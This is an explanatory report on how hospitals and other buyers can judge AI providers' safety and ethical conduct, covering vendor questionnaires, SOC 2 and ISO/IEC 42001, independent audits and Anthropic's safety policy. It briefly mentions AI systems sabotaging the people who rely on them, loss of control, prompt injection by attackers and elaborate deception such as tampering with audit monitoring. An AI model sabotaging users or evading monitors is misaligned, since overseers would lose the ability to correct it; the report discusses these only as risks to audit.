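# Choosing AI providers on safety and ethical practice: what buyers can assess and how

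## What a buyer is choosing, and why a provider's conduct is hard to see

Organisations and individuals who pay for access to large AI models usually compare them on price and on how well they do the work. Buyers can also compare how carefully the companies test for dangerous abilities before release, how they guard their systems against theft, what they do with customers' data, and which uses they refuse to sell their models for. Choosing partly on these grounds resembles ethical purchasing of food or clothing. In both cases, buyers can examine the product but can't see most of the conduct behind it, which for an AI model takes place inside the company that trained it (the developer).

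A hospital can learn a good deal about what an AI tool is good for by trialling it. For two months in early 2026, the hospital medicine division at Mayo Clinic in the United States offered its clinicians ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for organisations. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveyed the users soon after the start and again at the end. Clinicians named saving time as a benefit more often than any other, 14 of 20 in the early survey and 11 of 17 in the later one. Their most common worry at the start was invented or inaccurate answers and weak sourcing, which 10 of the 20 named. At first 11 of 20 respondents used the model for clinical reasoning, but by the end only 5 of 17 did, and writing and summarising documents had become the most common task. The samples were small and the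 surveys anonymous, so the results don't show whether individual clinicians changed their minds.

A buyer learns much less about the company from a pilot. Concern about privacy and data security rose from 4 of 20 respondents to 7 of 17, although the clinicians knew that the account complied with HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. Using the tool could not settle the matter, because the screen looks the same whether the company deletes a prompt or keeps it. The pilot also did not show whether OpenAI checks its models for help with biological weapons, or whether its safety staff can delay a launch. A clinician could ask the model a dangerous question and see whether it refuses, but one refusal reveals very little about how OpenAI tested the model.

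### Two reasons for caring

One reason a hospital should want to know this is its own exposure. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's memorandum for company boards, lists what can go wrong for an organisation that uses someone else's AI: the vendor may keep or reuse confidential data, the model may produce false or discriminatory output, and attackers may insert instructions into the text the model reads. The organisation that deploys the tool remains legally accountable, even though the vendor often has technical control. The memorandum's example is the US Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its alleged failure to test and oversee an AI system from an outside supplier.

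Service can also stop. IMD's *More than tech* (2025), an article from a Swiss business school, reports that TikTok was banned for its 170 million American users on 18 January 2025 and restored a day later after the president stepped in. Losing an AI model for a day would do more harm to a hospital that has built its record-keeping around it than the ban did to TikTok's users.

The other reason is the provider's effect on the world, including on people who never signed a contract with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks it recommends that outsiders examine into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development; unintended behaviour, up to loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system; theft of models or data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement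 of self-harm. Sales to armed forces, which some buyers object to and others support, also belong here. A hospital may care about these effects because of its public mission, or because the fees it pays help fund what the developer does next.

The two reasons call for different evidence. A promise to cover the hospital's legal costs in a copyright claim matters a great deal to the hospital's exposure, but it has no bearing on whether criminals can use the same model to write malware. Thorough testing for biological-weapons knowledge matters to the world but hardly affects the accuracy of a discharge letter.

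The same fact can count against a provider when a buyer considers its own exposure, and in the provider's favour when it considers the effect on the world. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock must agree to send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and may have people review them. With earlier models on Bedrock, the data stayed inside AWS. The change increases a hospital's exposure, because another company now holds patient information. It may also reduce harm to others, because a developer that never sees the traffic has little chance of noticing a customer who is planning an attack. Retention only makes such detection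 possible, so a buyer would still want to know how well Anthropic does it.

### Developer, cloud host and application maker

The Bedrock case also shows that several companies can stand between a model and its user. A hospital might buy a letter-writing assistant from a software firm, which rents the model from a cloud host, which received it from the developer. The provider, meaning the company the hospital contracts with, could be any of the three. The hospital may not know the others are involved, since Cleary Gottlieb warns that vendors often build in third-party AI without telling the customer.

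Researchers who work with medical data already deal with this chain. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2025) used patient records from a research database whose rules forbid sending them to ordinary online services. The research team accessed OpenAI's GPT models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, and ran two other models on its own machines.

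The developer chooses the training data, shapes the model's habits and decides which dangers to test for. A host or application maker can at most adjust the result. All three can affect filtering. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, the host may scan traffic for abuse, and the application maker writes the standing instructions sent to the model with each request and can add its own checks. If an assistant refuses to discuss overdoses with a doctor, any of the three may be responsible.

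Control over data retention depends on the model as well as the host. In the standard arrangement on Bedrock, AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out exceptions. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it, and eligible customers can ask for no retention at all. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. A customer who switches models on the same cloud therefore has to read the terms again.

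Updates can come from anywhere in the chain. A developer releases a new version, a host decides how long to offer the old one, and an application maker can replace the model without changing the product's name or screen. Cleary Gottlieb points out that a vendor adding AI to a service the customer already uses may not trigger a new review, and that a single check before signing is not enough for tools that keep changing.

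Buyers therefore have to put each question to the party that controls the answer. A software firm can explain its own filters first-hand, but it can usually only repeat what the model's developer has published about testing.

### What changes with an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. This gives the buyer several of the controls the provider would otherwise hold. Lausanne University Hospital could not send patient data to outside services, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) evaluated only open models. It covered only those with 1 to 24 billion parameters, partly because the hospital had limited computing capacity.

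*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital that ran a language model on its own premises, first for 28 physicians in a one-month pilot and then for 1,028 users. The hospital was responsible for hosting, security and oversight. Such a hospital decides what to keep and when to update, and no developer can suddenly alter the model or switch it off, but nobody else will repair a fault or add a missing filter. A buyer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company has less independence because the data goes to that company.

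Publishing a model's parameters lets outside researchers examine the model itself instead of querying it through the developer's service. But the developer cannot watch for misuse on other people's machines, recall copies, or stop someone from training the model not to refuse requests. Publication also doesn't make it easier to see how the developer trained and tested the model, because the parameters contain no record of it.

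### Why careful sellers lose out

When a seller knows more than the buyer, economists call it an information asymmetry. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account. Its lemons are bad used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

Akerlof showed that trade can stop entirely when buyers cannot see quality. Let the quality of cars, x, range evenly from 0 to 2, and suppose an owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. A price above 2 fails too, because even with every car on offer, the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold,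 even though the sale of any car could leave both sides better off.

AI models do sell, so a milder version is closer to the hospital's position. In an invented example, two kinds of developer offer equally capable assistants for a monthly fee per clinician. The careless kind has costs of $20, and the careful kind, which pays for testers and security staff, has costs of $26. If hospitals could tell which was which, they would pay $24 for the careless product and $34 for the careful one, giving the careless developer a profit of $4 and the careful one $8.

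Without the labels, a hospital will pay the average, $29, for either product if half the developers are careful. A careful developer then earns $3 per sale and a careless one $9, so a careful developer can gain $6 per sale by cutting its safety budget, without any customer noticing. As developers do this, the average falls. Once fewer than one in five is careful, the price drops below $26 and careful developers lose money on every sale.

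Brundage and colleagues expect this pattern in the market for the most capable models, because less cautious firms can make the same claims as responsible ones at lower cost. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to spending on safety teams and testing, and adds that candour can leave a firm worse off. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and rivals a list of them, while a competitor that says little avoids that exposure. The paper promotes certification as a remedy, but the incentive it describes does not depend on that remedy.

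The hospital example assumes that hospitals would pay $10 more for a careful provider. That is plausible when the provider's care protects the hospital, but less so when it protects strangers, who benefit without paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a separate market failure, in which developers have weaker reasons to prevent harms that fall on third parties. Perfect information would not correct it unless buyers also wanted to pay for other people's safety.

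Some experimental evidence suggests that a little information helps. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions over repeated rounds, either alone or by delegating them to an AI system from a pool that included low-quality systems. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped participants avoid the bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. However, quality in this experiment meant performance, which users eventually find out about.

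A provider's conduct is harder to judge. A used car shows its faults within months, so economists call it an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for those whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. The usual example, discussed in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), is car repair: the car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions goods that differ only in how they were produced, such as organic food and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. A developer's safety practice is largely of this kind, and a hospital could use a model for years without learning how its maker behaved.

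Dulleck and colleagues also tested what keeps sellers of credence goods honest, in an experiment with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for insufficient quality had a large effect. Letting buyers verify what they had received did little, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient where sellers were not liable. The experiment modelled repairs and treatments, where the buyer at least finds out if the problem persists, so it supports only a cautious inference that competition among AI developers will not by itself make them careful.

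*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that some vendors already promise to indemnify customers, and that start-ups and established insurers such as Munich Re sell AI cover. An insurer that pays for failures has a motive to find out who is careful. The paper concludes that it is now harder to claim a serious market failure, though it is too early to measure any effect on care. This is a fair objection to the lemons argument with respect to the buyer's exposure. However, Cleary Gottlieb finds that typical AI contracts limit or exclude indemnities for what the model generates, and an indemnity to a hospital does not compensate the victim of someone else's misuse.

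### Ranking the evidence

A buyer who cannot observe a provider's conduct has to rely on signs of it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) places such signs on a continuum according to how easily a company could fake them, and recommends looking for those that are hard to fake. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a promise is credible when breaking it would harm the party that made it politically, reputationally or financially.

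A company's general statement about itself is the weakest evidence, because a careless company can write the same sentence. On the product page for Bedrock, AWS assures customers that inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers", but in its technical documentation it tells them to turn on such sharing before certain models will run. The product page may be out of date. Either way, the technical documentation is better evidence, because customers' engineers would notice at once if it were wrong. Yet much of what buyers collect is the company's own account. *Choose your GenAI model providers, models, and use cases wisely*, a checklist from the law firm Katten, directs them mainly to the provider's documentation and to conversations with the provider.

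A company's admissions about its own model deserve more trust than its praise. A careless firm gains nothing by inventing a fault, and as Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, disclosing a real one has a downside for the firm. So a buyer who marks down the developer that lists the most known faults may be punishing it for being honest.

Disclosures required by law rank higher, because a false one can bring a penalty. US securities regulators have acted against companies for overstating their use of AI. But a company can meet a vague requirement with a vague statement, and penalties deter false statements only if somebody checks them.

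Observed conduct is even harder to fake, since the company has to act and accept the consequences. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that holds back a model for further tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a launch was delayed for safety or because the product was not ready.

Checks by outsiders can be the strongest evidence if the outsiders are independent and have access. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which the company knows the facts but has an interest in the answer, while outsiders without that interest often lack the facts. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. An audit that goes deeper is stronger evidence, but only on the matter it examined, so an excellent review of data security does not answer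 a buyer's questions about weapons or military sales.

A seal issued without an examination falls to the bottom of the ranking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies and claimed to verify them, but often had not checked them.

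## Vendor questionnaires, certificates and independent audits

Purchasing departments usually start with the cheapest evidence about an AI supplier. They send the vendor a questionnaire, then ask for documents that support the answers, such as security policies, test reports or the developer's system card (its published report on a model). Many buyers also want a certificate, and for a large or risky purchase they may look for an independent audit.

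In a questionnaire, the vendor writes the answers and supplies most of the documents, and often only the buyer checks them. For a certificate, the vendor hires an accounting firm or certification body to examine it against a published standard, but the vendor chooses which parts of its business are examined. In an independent audit, outsiders see evidence that the company doesn't publish and reach their own conclusions. Buyers can write a questionnaire quickly, but few can order an audit. A hospital can't send investigators into OpenAI, for example, so it depends on audits that developers have already accepted.

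### What vendors write in a questionnaire

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors disclose in the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition. The coalition began in 2023 as a group of US state and local governments and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance, governance and intended use, which vendors can answer in any format. The coalition keeps a registry of completed sheets, many of them public. Its reviewers mainly check that each sheet is complete and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

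The researchers collected the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means specific information. The team also interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

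Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One seller of software that detects objects in city images wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", legally and to a standard above industry best practice, which gives a buyer no information about the images. Another ten sheets, which got the middle score, typically named a type of source, such as government web pages, without explaining how the vendor obtained the data or whom the data represented.

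On evaluation, 22 of 39 sheets again got the lowest score. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 sheets, although they named a measure in 18 of those. No sheet got the top score for performance, which required the test method, the results, the tester's name, and a plan for repeating the test. None of the vendors with results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products. Some vendors reported something other than accuracy. One reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which matters to a buyer's budget but doesn't measure errors in the reports.

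These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed. A firm with the lowest score may have tested its product thoroughly and written nothing about it. The vendors had also chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so a wider sample might well score worse. Many of them sell specialised applications, such as tools for checking building permits, so the results apply more directly to a firm that sells a hospital a letter-writing assistant than to the developer of the underlying model.

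### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared competitors would see their answers. Anyone can use public-records laws to request documents that a company sends to a US government agency, and one vendor warned that a rival could get its answers this way. Another said of its methods, "that's our edge". A private hospital can keep answers confidential more easily than a city can, because it can sign a confidentiality agreement and is not usually subject to those laws.

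Other vendors did not know the answers. A firm that builds on OpenAI's GPT models has no access to the training data and can't describe it, so buyers have to ask the developer. Some vendors asked the coalition to add standard options for the common models because, as one put it, "everyone is using GPT".

Many vendors also treated the sheet as advertising, which is understandable when the registry displays their products to potential buyers. Some customers encouraged this by giving vendors little reason to list their products' weaknesses. One agency employee, for example, cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

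The researchers still think the questionnaire is a good way to start a conversation, even though it works badly as an evaluation, because buyers can see from a thin answer what to ask next. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it trusted that nobody was trying to catch it out. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify quality based on completed questionnaires alone, and suggest that governments add trials, system tests and independent audits.

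The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It rests on what interviewees said, and the researchers did not follow purchases to see whether conversations led to better disclosure. They also did the research in partnership with the coalition's leadership. Even so, a buyer can reasonably give more weight to a vague answer to a precise private question than to vagueness on a public form, where most vendors are vague.

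### Making "90% accuracy" checkable

One vendor in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a hospital gets that answer from a firm whose software reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. The firm tested it on 1,000 messages, of which 100 were urgent. Three very different products could truthfully claim the same 90%:

| Product | Urgent messages flagged | Other messages flagged by mistake | Total errors | Accuracy |
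|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Flags sparingly | 40 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Flags freely | 95 of 100 | 95 of 900 | 100 | 90% |

The first product flags nothing, so it is useless, and the second misses most of the patients who need help. The third catches nearly all of them but also raises 95 false alarms. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for public buyers, recommends looking beyond accuracy to precision and recall. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the software flags, here 0%, 40% and 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 50% for both the second and third products. A hospital that worries most about missed emergencies would choose the third, but it could not use the vendor's original answer to tell the three apart.

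The hospital could write back with these questions:

- How many urgent messages did the software miss, and how many others did it flag by mistake?
- How many messages did you test, where did they come from, and how did you select them?
- Had you used any of them to build or adjust the software?
- Who decided which messages were urgent, and how often did those people disagree?
- Which version did you test, on which underlying model, with what settings, and when?
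- Did the results differ between groups of patients, for example by age or language?
- Can we see the test set, or run the same test on our own messages?

The smaller the test, the more chance can affect the result. If the software gets 45 of 50 messages right, its true accuracy on similar messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96% (a 95% confidence interval). With 900 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. But the messages also need to suit the intended use, since even a thousand from a dental practice would be a poor guide to how the software would perform on a cancer ward.

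Asking whether the test messages had been used before helps the hospital spot a score that reflects memory. If a firm adjusted its software until it did well on a set of messages, the score shows only that the software can handle those messages. Asking who decided how urgent each message was can reveal a similar weakness, because some firms let another AI model mark the answers. That can be reasonable, but the hospital would then want to know how often that model agreed with nurses. Because the model underlying the software can change, a score without a version and a date may describe software that the hospital will never use.

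A good reply might read: "In March we ran version 4.1 on 1,000 messages that two hospitals had received in January. We had used none of them in development. Two nurses labelled each message and a third settled disagreements. The software flagged 95 of the 100 urgent messages and 95 of the other 900. You can repeat the test during your trial." This is still a self-report, but the hospital can check half a dozen of its statements, and the firm takes a risk if any of them is false.

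A buyer can question a developer's safety claim, such as "we rigorously test our models for dangerous capabilities", in the same way as a claim of "90% accuracy". The buyer can ask which dangers the developer tests for, whether the testers worked on the model customers will get, and whether they could switch off its safety filters. It can also ask how long the testers had, whether outsiders took part and who paid them, and what the developer changed as a result. An application maker can forward these questions to the developer.

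Supporting documents help if they record what happened. A completed checklist for a model release, with dates and names, is evidence of what staff did, whereas a written release policy only describes what they should do. However, the company still chose which checklist to show.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

Buyers who lack the time or expertise to assess a provider themselves often rely on certificates. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use SOC 2 and ISO standards as a shortcut for deciding whether a company is well run.

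SOC 2 is, strictly speaking, a report by an accounting firm on how a service company protects its systems and data, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report gives the accountants' opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed as of one date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, they might check whether a sample of former employees promptly lost access to customers' data when they left.

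The full audit report is much more useful than the logo on a vendor's website, and vendors usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. It describes the tests, lists the failures, and names the precautions left to customers and any suppliers the auditors did not examine. For example, a firm that uses AI to write patient letters could have a report with no failures that excludes its cloud host and the model's developer, which together handle every letter.

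ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certification body reads the documents, checks whether staff follow them, returns every year, and renews the certificate after three years.

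Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a minimum standard for a model's behaviour. An ISO auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and that staff followed it. But the standard doesn't limit how much help the model may give, and the auditor doesn't have to try to get such help from it. SOC 2's "processing integrity" criterion covers whether a system handles data completely and as authorised, not whether a model invents a diagnosis. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificate exists for model behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular use. A SOC 2 report is therefore good evidence about the hospital's exposure to a data leak, but almost none about a developer's effect on the world.

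Large developers and hosts hold these credentials, each for a particular scope. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered four services, including Bedrock. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one for its AI management system, and Microsoft followed that year with one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT, so the report does not cover a doctor who pastes notes into a personal account. The Bedrock certificate covers how Amazon runs the service, not how Anthropic or Meta trained the models offered there. Because scopes change and certificates expire, a buyer should ask for the current certificate and check its scope, issuer and date.

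### A proposal for auditing developers

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute to promote outside audits of the most capable models. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor.

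Brundage and colleagues published their detailed proposal the same month. They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge each company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer might guard its public chatbot carefully while its staff use a more powerful unreleased model with fewer safeguards. It might also protect customer accounts well but store the model's parameters insecurely, and a thief who took them could run the model without the developer's filters.

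The proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusion. It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
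| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
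| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 the auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. They would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 they might report that they had repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Both conclusions are favourable, but only the level 2 audit gives a buyer reason to believe the company's other test results.

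Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for any developer within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

Auditors need this access for three reasons. They must test the model without its filters to find out how much harm it could do if the filters failed. They must keep their questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. They must also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. The developer, for its part, needs assurance that its secrets will not leak, so the proposal borrows methods from company mergers. In a merger, a small team reads confidential files in a sealed-off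 room and takes no part in decisions that the information could bias.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date, because a developer can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool within days of the auditors leaving. The authors therefore want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change, much as an aviation firm has to seek to amend its certificate if it changes how it operates. That will be hard to arrange while AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

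The proposal admits a more basic difficulty. Financial auditors work from detailed rules on what counts as a correct account, but no widely accepted rules of that kind exist for the safety of advanced AI. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had done enough.

The plan also leaves out many of the companies that buyers deal with. It covers developers of closed models, whose parameters stay inside the company, but not firms that only build on someone else's model. To assess the letter-writing assistant, a hospital would have to combine an audit of the developer with its own checks on the application.

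### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access is of little use if it is afraid to displease the company. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved false, as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. For AI audits, they say that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company under audit, and that audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting and publish their financial ties. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

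An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its revenue. In finance, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees. The authors suspect that AI auditors will struggle to stay below that limit, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

An auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to be lenient if they hope for next year's contract or continued access. The authors would prefer funding that does not come directly from the audited company, and they require it at level 3. They wanted progress on alternative funding by the end of 2026.

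Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work from wider auditing. That is a reason to apply the conditions to every audit a developer announces, whoever carries it out. It does not make the conditions wrong, and strict ones would bind these organisations too.

### Audits that developers have accepted

Some outside reviews came before the proposal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits, although three of them work at METR. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

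In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the two companies, said they would welcome evaluators inside them. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter responding to them, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

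The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They set no date for the auditors to finish. A developer could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract, without giving customers any findings to read. Many organisations rent models through Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six.

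Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A buyer applying the proposal's rule on separating audits from consulting would want to know how much Accenture earns from work involving Anthropic's models.

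The other arrangement is with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team access similar to an employee's and said METR would publish its results. It also listed Anthropic's conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the six employees worked in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

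METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, deals with the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic's own policy calls for closer attention. A customer who had only Anthropic's report would not have had this second opinion.

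The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a developer can still withhold. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

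Readers of the assessment therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't follow the reasoning that connects the two, so they have to trust METR's judgement. That is much better than trusting Anthropic's description of itself, but it falls short of an audit that another expert could check. METR's access goes beyond what level 1 requires, though the assessment covers only one risk.

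A company can redact an audit report in good faith. Brundage and colleagues accept shortened public versions, provided that the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. It matters much more whether the company can change the conclusions, and whether the auditor can tell the public about the cuts. Buyers have reason to ask about both. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays an October 2026 Reuters report, both companies tried to control what outside auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

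Even if evaluators had access and the right to publish, the quality of their tests would still be in doubt. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch).

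From January 2027, a customer of any of the six signatories can ask which auditor the company has hired and who pays the auditor. The customer can also ask which models and risks the contract covers, when the auditor will report, and whether it can publish an unwelcome conclusion without the company's permission. A developer that has an audit under way can easily answer these questions without revealing trade secrets.

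## Safety frameworks, system cards and legally required reports

For the most severe risks, auditors usually judge a developer against its own safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the developer tests for and the steps it commits to take when a model becomes dangerous enough. Buyers can read these policies without signing anything. The largest developers also publish a system card when they release a major model, and some laws now require both kinds of document.

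In a typical framework, the developer names a risk, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and works out how the harm could happen. It then sets a threshold, the level of model ability at which it must act. It tests new models, and if the results reach the threshold, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or better protection against theft of the model. Someone with authority then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to release the model or keep training it.

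A developer that sets its threshold before testing has less room to explain away a bad result later, when a rival is about to launch. Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it begins for the same reason. But a developer may still overlook a risk, test too weakly to find an ability, or choose a threshold so vague that no result clearly crosses it.

### One risk traced through Anthropic's policy

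Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four dangers: two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving AI systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them, and one involving AI that automates research. For now, Anthropic applies the research threshold only to research on AI, partly because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

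The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

Anthropic defines a doubling of progress with an example. Suppose a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two years. Progress has doubled when the developer achieves that 81-fold growth in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

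The normal year is harder to define. Anthropic compares the present pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect today without that help, which nobody can observe. The trend must also look likely to speed up further. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle these points.

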